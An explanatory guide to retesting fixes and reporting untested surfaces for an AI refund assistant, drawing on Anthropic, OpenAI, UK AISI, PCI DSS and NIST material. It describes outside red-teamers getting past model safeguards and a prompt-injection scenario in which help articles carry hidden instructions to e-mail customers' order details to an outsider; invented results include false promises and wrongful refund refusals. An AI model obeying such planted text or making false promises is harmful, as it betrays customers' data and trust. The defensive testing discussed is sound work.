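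Users were already complaining about Claude Code's quality for other reasons. While investigating, Anthropic ran ablations, removing lines from the system prompt to see what each one contributed, and used a broader set of evaluations than before. One evaluation showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and Anthropic removed the line responsible on 20 April.

More weeks of the original tests might not have helped, because the drop appeared in an evaluation from the broader set. The drop was also small, which made it hard to detect. If it was three percentage points from a pass rate of 80%, detecting it with 90% power would have taken about 3,200 independent runs of each version. Some drops of this size will also appear by chance when a team checks many prompt lines against many evaluations, but this one is more believable because it appeared with two models.

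Ablation can miss lines that have the same effect. If two lines in a prompt each make the assistant too brief, removing either one alone may change nothing, so both will look harmless. Anthropic says the length limit caused harm in combination with other prompt changes, so testers should also try removing related lines together.

Anthropic now promises to run a broad set of evaluations on each model for every change to Claude Code's system prompt, and to continue the ablations. Changes that could make the model less capable will also go through a waiting period.

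### The states of a finding

"Fixed" can mean that a developer has changed some code or that a tester has failed to make the problem happen again. The shop can avoid the confusion by giving each finding one of five states:

| State | Meaning | The false promise, for example |
|---|---|---|
| Open | The failure is known and no fix is in production | The assistant makes the promise in 10 of 50 runs |
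| Fixed but not retested | A fix is in production, but nobody has repeated the tests on it | The developer has reworded the instructions |
| Retested in part | Some of the planned tests have passed and others have not run | 59 clean runs in English web chat, none by e-mail |
| Closed | Every planned test has passed on the production path | The original scenario, the variants and the regression tests have all passed |
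| Reopened | The failure has appeared again after the finding was closed | A customer receives the promise by e-mail in November |

If a retest fails, the finding goes back to "open". If a later change makes the retest out of date, the finding goes back to "fixed but not retested". The record should give the number of runs, because for a finding about a model's behavior, "closed" means only that the failure rate is below some limit. A plan that requires a failure rate under 5% needs 59 runs if it allows no failures and 93 if it allows one.

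A finding may need a separate status for each model or channel. Anthropic rolled back the faulty sampling code for Claude Haiku 3.5 on 4 September 2025. It later noticed user reports of similar problems with Opus 3 and rolled back the code for that model on 12 September. It could not reproduce the fault on Sonnet 4 but rolled the code back there as well. A single entry marked "fixed" on 5 September would have been wrong for Opus 3. A clean retest of Sonnet 4 would have proved little, because tests had not shown the fault before the rollback either.

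Even well-resourced testers may be unable to retest a fix. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports that the UK AI Security Institute found a way around GPT-5.5's safeguards. OpenAI updated the safeguards several times, but a configuration problem prevented the institute from verifying the final version.

OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI* (2025) describes a repair to ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer for its user. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) found two vulnerabilities and combined them into an attack that worked about half the time. OpenAI says it fixed them within one business day but doesn't report a retest. If the fix had been ineffective, five more attempts at the original form of the attack would all have failed only about 3% of the time.

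### Two rules about retesting

The PCI Security Standards Council's *Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard* (PCI DSS, 2024) already requires companies that handle card payments to run penetration tests, in which testers attack a system as a criminal would. A company must correct the exploitable weaknesses the tests find, in line with its own assessment of the risk, and then repeat the tests to verify the corrections.

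The Japan AI Safety Institute's *Guide to Red Teaming Methodology on AI Safety* (2025) covers a similar exercise for systems built on language models. (Red teaming means testing a system from an attacker's point of view.) The guide is more flexible about what happens after a fix:

| | PCI DSS | Japan AI Safety Institute |
|---|---|---|
| Force | A requirement that assessors check | Guidance |
| After a fix | Repeat the penetration testing | Check the configuration, review documents, or repeat the red teaming "if necessary" |
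| Who tests | A qualified tester, organizationally independent, inside or outside the company | The red team dissolves once management approves the improvement plan |
| Further tests | At least every 12 months and after any significant change | Periodically or as needed after release |
| Records | Keep test and repair results for at least 12 months | Keep the attack records, so that testers can reproduce the attack after the fix |
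| Number of repeats | Not specified | Not specified |

Under the Japanese guide, a company could confirm a fix by reading documents, even though the guide elsewhere calls for testers to reproduce the attack from the records. The red team may have left before the fix is ready, so whoever repeats the attack will depend on the team's notes. For the refund assistant, those notes would need to include the full conversation, the configuration and the failure rate, because a screenshot of one bad reply doesn't show how often such replies occur.

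The PCI DSS rule is better on this point, but it comes from conventional security testing, where a weakness is normally either present or absent and one retest can show which. The Japanese guide says that a language model's behavior varies and that testers may not be able to reproduce it. It recommends several layers of defense and continuous tuning, but no minimum number of runs. The shop would do best to combine the compulsory retest from PCI DSS with its own run counts.

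The PCI Security Standards Council warns that when a penetration test finds nothing, the reason is usually the tester's shortcomings rather than a secure system. It is reasonable to have the same suspicion about a retest that finds nothing if the person who made the fix also chose the attacks.

### Repeated rounds with an outside tester

OpenAI's 2025 account also describes a longer collaboration with UK AISI, which tested safeguards against biological misuse in ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5 from May to August 2025. After each round of testing on prototypes, OpenAI strengthened the safeguards and UK AISI tested them again. The two teams met roughly once a week.

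UK AISI produced more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports. Some led OpenAI to change the product's code or configuration, others to change how it enforced its policies, and others to retrain the classifiers that look for dangerous content. OpenAI used a set of attacks that UK AISI had found both to improve its monitoring system and to measure it. That measurement alone could not show whether the improvements worked against other attacks, but the next round of testing could, because UK AISI's testers were free to look for new ones.

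According to OpenAI, UK AISI considers that the safeguards became substantially stronger. Late in the testing, finding a universal attack took sophisticated techniques and triggered many warnings, which would probably have gotten an ordinary user banned. The testers had advantages that real attackers lack, including internal documents and accounts that OpenAI's system would not ban.

OpenAI is describing work on its own products, and it gives no success rates from before and after the repairs. The testers' greater effort is still useful evidence, because they knew the system better by August than in May, which should have made new attacks easier to find.

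## Reporting what was not tested

After the fix for the false promise about a held refund, the testers had 59 clean runs in English web chat but ran no tests by e-mail. If they report only that the problem is "fixed", a manager may trust the assistant's e-mails, where nobody has checked the repair. Listing the repair as "not tested" would leave out the 59 clean runs in web chat.

### Six kinds of gap

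"Not tested" can describe at least six situations, and they need different remedies.

| Kind of gap | Example from the refund assistant | What would close it |
|---|---|---|
| Never tested | Conversations by e-mail | Write scenarios and run them |
| Tested on a different path | Refunds through a dummy payment service | Repeat the tests on the production path, or measure how much the difference matters |
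| Tested with too few runs | 60 clean runs of a scenario that needs 299 | Finish the planned runs |
| Blocked by missing access | The hardware that the model's host uses | Get the access, or find a test that works without it |
| Excluded by agreement | The second language | Make a new agreement |
| Tested before a later change | Late returns, tested just before the shop changed its return period | Repeat the affected tests |

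There were no failures in 60 runs of the scenario where a help article contains hidden instructions to e-mail a customer's order details to an outsider. This puts the failure rate below 4.9% at 95% confidence, but the shop wanted it below 1%, so the result is inconclusive. The report should give both the number of runs and the number required, because "not tested" would ignore the evidence from these runs and "60 out of 60 passed" would imply that they were enough.

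When testers left something out because they lacked access, the report should name whoever could provide it. For example, the UK AI Security Institute needed a working configuration from OpenAI to verify GPT-5.5's final safeguards, so more hours of testing would not have helped.

There are often good reasons to agree to leave something out of a test. For example, OpenAI excluded people who hadn't allowed the use of their data from its replay study. But a customer who writes to a shop in a language the testers agreed to skip had no part in that agreement, and her refund can go wrong just as easily as if they had forgotten the language. The report should therefore record who agreed to the exclusion and why.

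Gaps that open after a change are the easiest to miss, because the old passes are still on file.

A surface can also be tested in one respect and not in another. The shop's testers have sent scripted refund requests through the e-mail channel to confirm that the permission check is connected, but they have never held a conversation there. The entry for what was not tested should read "conversations by e-mail", because "e-mail" alone would wrongly imply that the channel was never tested at all.

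### What to write for each gap

Each entry should name the untested surface, the reason it was not tested, the harm a failure there could cause, the interim protection, an owner and a review date.

The description of the harm should be specific enough for a manager to act on. For example, "the assistant could pay refunds of up to $100 that customers are no longer due" is more useful than "financial risk" because it includes an amount and a cause.

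An interim protection should count only if someone has tested it. To guard against the hidden instructions, the shop could add a temporary rule that the e-mail tool may send messages only to the customer's registered address. The rule is ordinary code, so the testers can check it by writing a test call that tries to send a message to an outside address. A promise that staff will "keep an eye on it" is worth little unless the entry records who reads which conversations and how often.

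The owner of an entry for an untested surface should be someone who can fund the missing tests or switch the feature off, and a tester usually can't do either. There should also be a consequence if the review date passes without progress. Otherwise people can keep renewing the entry, and the surface could stay untested indefinitely without anyone having decided that it should.

### The heading in older software standards

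Software testers have kept lists like this for decades. IEEE 829, a standard for test documents first published by the engineering association IEEE in 1983, gave test plans one heading for features to be tested and another for features not to be tested. Under the second, testers were to list the features and significant combinations of features they would not test, and give reasons. Refunds by e-mail in the second language would belong there even if the testers had tried refunds, e-mail and the second language separately.

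ISO/IEC/IEEE 29119-3, which replaced IEEE 829 in 2013, treats exclusions and their reasons as part of the scope in a test plan. It also describes an end-of-testing report that covers departures from the plan and remaining risks. The report matters because a plan can list only the gaps that people chose in advance. The shop's managers could have listed the second language as a gap in the plan, but not the late-return tests, which became out of date only after they had passed.

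Both standards come from conventional software testing, so teams that use these templates for an AI system should add the number of runs themselves.

### What NIST and the international network ask for

US guidance on this is still a draft. On January 30, 2026, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* invited comments on AI 800-2, a document about testing language models and agents with automated benchmarks. The last of its three parts covers analysis and reporting. According to the trade news site Executive Gov, the draft advises evaluators to make qualified claims and not to overgeneralize from their results. For example, "the model answered 80% of these 200 medical questions correctly with this prompt" is a qualified claim, while "the model has good medical knowledge" overgeneralizes.

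The practices are voluntary, and NIST asked commenters which were established and which were only emerging. The comment period ended on March 31, but NIST doesn't seem to have published a final version by early December 2026.

NIST has published other drafts in the meantime. *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026) describes a four-stage method for designing tests around an organization's own goals, which suits the refund assistant better than a benchmark does. NIST opened another draft, *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), for comment on November 24.

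The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science is more direct about exclusions. Formerly called the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, it brings together ten governments and the bodies they run, including the United States, the United Kingdom, the European Union and Japan. Its July 2026 guide for outside evaluators, *Best Practice*, advises them to define what they want to measure before they start, specify the scope and "acknowledge any excluded aspects", because a precise definition limits the claims that the results can support.

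Several of its other recommendations would make gaps easier to find afterwards. Evaluators should record which company served the model, whether its safeguards were on and why, and which settings they tried and rejected. They should also label every run as debugging, development or final, so that nobody later counts a debugging run as evidence.

The guide states that it doesn't cover attacks on safeguards, tests of agents, tests of how likely a model is to behave in a certain way, or studies of how much AI helps people with a task. It points to other guidance for several of these. The refund assistant is an agent, so it is formally out of scope, although the network says the guide's practices also apply to many tests of agents. The guide also leaves out the interpretation of results, which is a pity because that is where people usually turn a narrow result into a broad claim.

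Neither a test plan nor a scope written beforehand can include what goes wrong later. The network's glossary describes it as best practice for evaluators to preregister their experiments, which means documenting and approving them before they begin. If the shop's testers do this, they can compare the plan with the logs at the end and add anything planned but not run to the list of gaps.

### How much evaluators disclose now

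Published AI results seldom include even basic test settings in a form that others can use. Reuel, Chim and colleagues (*Evaluation Cards*, 2026) collected results for 5,816 models on 635 benchmarks. (The abstract gives 101,843 results, the main text 101,955.) They drew on a community database of test results, automatically generated descriptions of benchmarks, and public catalogs of models. Software matched the different names that sources use for the same model or benchmark so the researchers could compare the records.

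One measure of missing information was whether the record for each combination of model, benchmark and scoring rule contained the minimum needed to run the test again. The minimum was the temperature and maximum output length, plus the harness, evaluation plan and evaluation limits for agent benchmarks. At least one required item was missing for 48,698 of 50,461 combinations, or 96.5%.

| Information | Share of combinations where it was missing |
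|---|---|
| Maximum output length | 95.6% |
| Temperature | 93.9% |
| Evaluation plan (agent benchmarks only) | 100% |
| Evaluation limits (agent benchmarks only) | 100% |

For each benchmark, they also counted how many fields were filled in from a 28-field description, which includes the benchmark's goals, scoring rules, intended uses and known limitations. The median was 10.7%, or three of the 28 fields. The score and its type were always filled in, and the link to a preregistered plan was always empty.

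These figures probably overstate how much evaluators leave out. Only 211 of the 635 benchmarks had a matching description in the source the researchers used, so most of the other 424 would have had nearly empty records even if their own papers described them well. A temperature reported in a company's PDF may also be missing from the database. The study is better evidence of what readers can find in shared records than of what evaluators have written down.

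The gap between developers and outsiders is harder to explain away. For 180 pairs of model and benchmark, the database had results from both the model's developer and somebody else. On average, the developers' records contained 0.0% of the basic settings and the outsiders' contained 16.6%. Outsiders may record more settings partly because many of them use standard evaluation software that saves the settings automatically. If so, developers have a good reason to use it too.

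Readers usually can't fill the gaps from a second source, because 98.2% of the pairs had results from only one party. Of the 181 groups where several organizations reported the same measure, 94 showed differences above the study's 5% threshold. Reuel and colleagues note that the threshold doesn't account for random variation, so some of those differences may be due to chance.

The study measures missing settings but can't detect a missing surface. A record for the refund assistant could have every field filled in and still not show that nobody had tested the assistant by e-mail.

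### A coverage statement for the refund assistant

The following statement runs about one page, and its results are invented. It expands the short version, the one with 490 passes in 500 runs. Since that version, the testers have copied the latest help articles and switched to the public chat page, so two of the path differences are gone. The shop has also added temporary protections.

| Coverage statement, November 10 | Invented results |
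|---|---|
| System | Refund assistant, version 15 of the instructions, fixed model version, medium reasoning. Release planned for November 16 |
| Dates of tests | November 2 to 6 |
| Path | Production model, instructions and filters, current help articles, public chat page. Dummy payment service, one reserved server, a new conversation for every run. Hardware unknown |
| Conversations | 50 scenarios, ten runs each, in English web chat only: 4 of 24 cells in the coverage matrix, about 60% of real conversations. 490 of 500 runs passed. No runs discarded |
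| Still valid after later changes | 45 scenarios, of which 441 of 450 runs passed (98%, interval 96.2% to 98.9%) |
| Failures in those 450 runs | Five wrong statements about the shop's policies and four refusals of refunds that customers were due. No refunds that the shop's rules forbid |
| Fixed rules | 13 constructed calls, all with the correct decision and state: the nine standard cases and four for the temporary protections. Six end-to-end tests, covering two rules on three channels, all passed. All six failed with the permission check switched off, as they should |
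| Known finding | False promise about held refunds: 59 clean runs since the fix in English web chat, none by e-mail. Retested in part |
| Surface list | 44 surfaces from two independent lists. Their overlap suggests that at least six more exist |
| Everything else | Untested unless this statement says otherwise |

The gaps follow in a second table.

| Gap | Kind and reason | Possible harm | Protection for now | Owner | Review |
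|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations by e-mail and partner API | Never tested: no scenarios yet | Money or order details go to the wrong person | Staff approve every refund and read every reply before it goes out | Head of customer service | November 30 |
| Real payments | Different path: dummy payment service | The shop pays twice after a timeout | The permission check ignores repeated requests, and accounts staff compare payments with orders daily | Head of payments | November 20 |
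| Conversations resumed after a break | Different path: every run was a new conversation | The assistant forgets a refund and requests another | The $100 limit applies to the total for the order | Lead developer | November 20 |
| Hidden instructions in help articles | Too few runs: 60 of 299, all clean | Order details go to an outsider | The e-mail tool writes only to the customer's registered address | Lead developer | November 11 |
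| The host's servers and hardware | Missing access: the host doesn't disclose them | Worse replies on some servers | 20 scenarios every night through the normal route | Lead developer | November 30 |
| Second language | Excluded: the testers and the head of customer service agreed to wait for a fluent reviewer | The assistant misunderstands a request | Staff approve every refund | Head of customer service | November 30 |
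| Late returns | Tested before a change: the return period fell from 30 days to 14 on November 9 | Refunds of up to $100 that customers are no longer due | None | Head of customer service | November 11 |

The late-return entry also changed the main result. Five of the 50 scenarios depend on the return period, so their 50 runs no longer count, even though 49 of them passed. The pass rate is 98% with or without them, but a report that cited all 500 runs as current evidence would be wrong.

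The constructed calls also tested the temporary protections. Three were for $20 refunds, one by e-mail, one through the partner API and one in the second language. The permission check normally allows refunds of that size, but here it should hold them for staff. The fourth was a request for the e-mail tool to write to an outside address.

### Rewriting "the assistant is safe for refunds"

These results don't support the sentence the shop would probably like to publish, because nearly every part of it covers more than the testers tested.

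| Part of the claim | What a reader may take it to include | What the testers have evidence for |
|---|---|---|
| "The assistant" | Every version, now and later | Version 15 of the instructions, with a fixed model version |
| "is" | From now on | Runs between November 2 and 6 that later changes haven't affected |
| "safe" | Nothing bad happens | No refunds that the shop's rules forbid |
| "for refunds" | Any request, however it arrives | 45 scenarios in English web chat, with a dummy payment service |

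The strongest claim that the results support is something like this:

> In tests from November 2 to 6, version 15 of the refund assistant handled 441 of 450 runs correctly, across 45 scenarios in English web chat with a dummy payment service. It issued no refunds that the shop's rules forbid. At 95% confidence, the average rate of such refunds in these scenarios is below 0.7%. The code that holds refunds over $100 and refuses refunds on other customers' orders gave the correct result in every direct test, and it was connected on all three channels.

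The last sentence can cover all three channels because it is about ordinary code.

The 0.7% limit applies to the average failure rate across the 45 scenarios, and any one of them could still fail up to 26% of the time. The limit also doesn't apply to new situations. If all ten runs of a scenario always turned out the same way, it would rise to 6.4%, and even that assumes the scenarios were a random sample, when they were picked by hand.

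Adding "generally" or "in most cases" to the original sentence would make the claim vaguer without telling readers that it came from web chat. A qualified claim should be easier to prove wrong than the original. If someone repeats the 45 scenarios and finds forbidden refunds in 3% of runs, the long version is wrong, but the shop could defend "generally safe" against almost any result.

Few customers will read a paragraph with a confidence level in it, so the shop could tell them, "We have tested refunds in English web chat. If you ask for a refund any other way, a member of staff checks it first." This version leaves out the numbers but claims no more than the full one.

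### Objections to publishing gaps

A public list of gaps could help attackers. Someone who reads that nobody has finished testing the assistant against hidden instructions in help articles will know what to try first. This help is limited, since anyone can e-mail the shop and see what happens, and an untested surface isn't necessarily a weak one. But details such as the exact wording of a planted instruction that worked twice, or the fact that a protection starts only on Friday, would save an attacker real effort.

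The usual solution is to keep a complete internal version and a separate public one. The public version can describe a gap in more general terms ("we have not finished testing how the assistant handles hostile text in documents") and leave out attack wordings, dates and the names of owners, but it must not make broader claims than the internal version does. A partner deciding whether to connect its software to the shop needs to know that nobody has tested conversations through the partner API, so if the public version leaves this out, the shop should tell the partner privately.

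The versions for researchers and for other readers should come from the same record, because separately written documents soon contradict each other. Evaluation Cards uses one record to show researchers which settings are missing and to give other readers a sentence such as "How this model was prompted during testing is not documented."

Legal exposure is a more difficult objection. If a customer loses money through a gap that the shop had written down, her lawyer can show that the shop knew about it. How much this matters depends on the country and the contract, so a company should take legal advice before it publishes. But leaving the gap out is also risky. The test plan, logs and staff e-mails may show what the shop knew anyway, and a public claim that the assistant is "safe for refunds" could itself be misleading. An entry with a tested protection and a review date that somebody kept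 is at least evidence of care. The worst record is probably one showing that a serious gap was left alone for a year. Lawyers can reasonably edit the public wording, but they shouldn't remove surfaces from the internal list, because the testers need it.

A list of gaps also can't be complete, since nobody can list a surface that nobody has thought of. The statement should admit this, as the shop's does by estimating that at least six surfaces are unlisted. Under the last row of the first table, everything counts as untested unless the statement says otherwise, so leaving a gap off the list doesn't imply that something works. The shop has to list what it tested accurately, but it only has to include the most important gaps it knows about.

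The most serious objection is that a neat list may become an excuse. Once a gap has an owner and a date, it looks under control, and a manager may feel entitled to release the product with 20 of the 24 cells in the matrix still empty. Reporting alone can't prevent this, so the shop also needs a rule that some gaps block a release. It might be:

> A gap blocks release if a failure there could move money, reveal customer data or do something the shop cannot undo, and no tested protection would prevent that.

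The shop should adopt the rule before it sees any results, because it's much easier to call a gap minor when the launch is six days away. The block can apply to one feature rather than the whole product. For example, if staff weren't checking refunds and replies by e-mail, the shop could release the web chat and leave the assistant off for e-mail.

It also helps to list the cost of closing each gap. At $0.20 a run, the 239 missing runs for hidden instructions would cost about $48. Creating a new set of 50 e-mail scenarios at $20 each and running each one ten times would cost about $1,100. A manager can defend postponing the e-mail scenarios for a few weeks while staff check every reply, but any delay in the hidden-instruction runs would be hard to defend.

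Under this rule, only the late-return entry blocks the release on November 16. The assistant could issue refunds that customers are no longer due, and the approval rule wouldn't stop any that keep an order's total at $100 or less. To lift the block, the testers have to update the five scenarios for the new 14-day period and get a satisfactory result from 50 new runs, which would cost $10.
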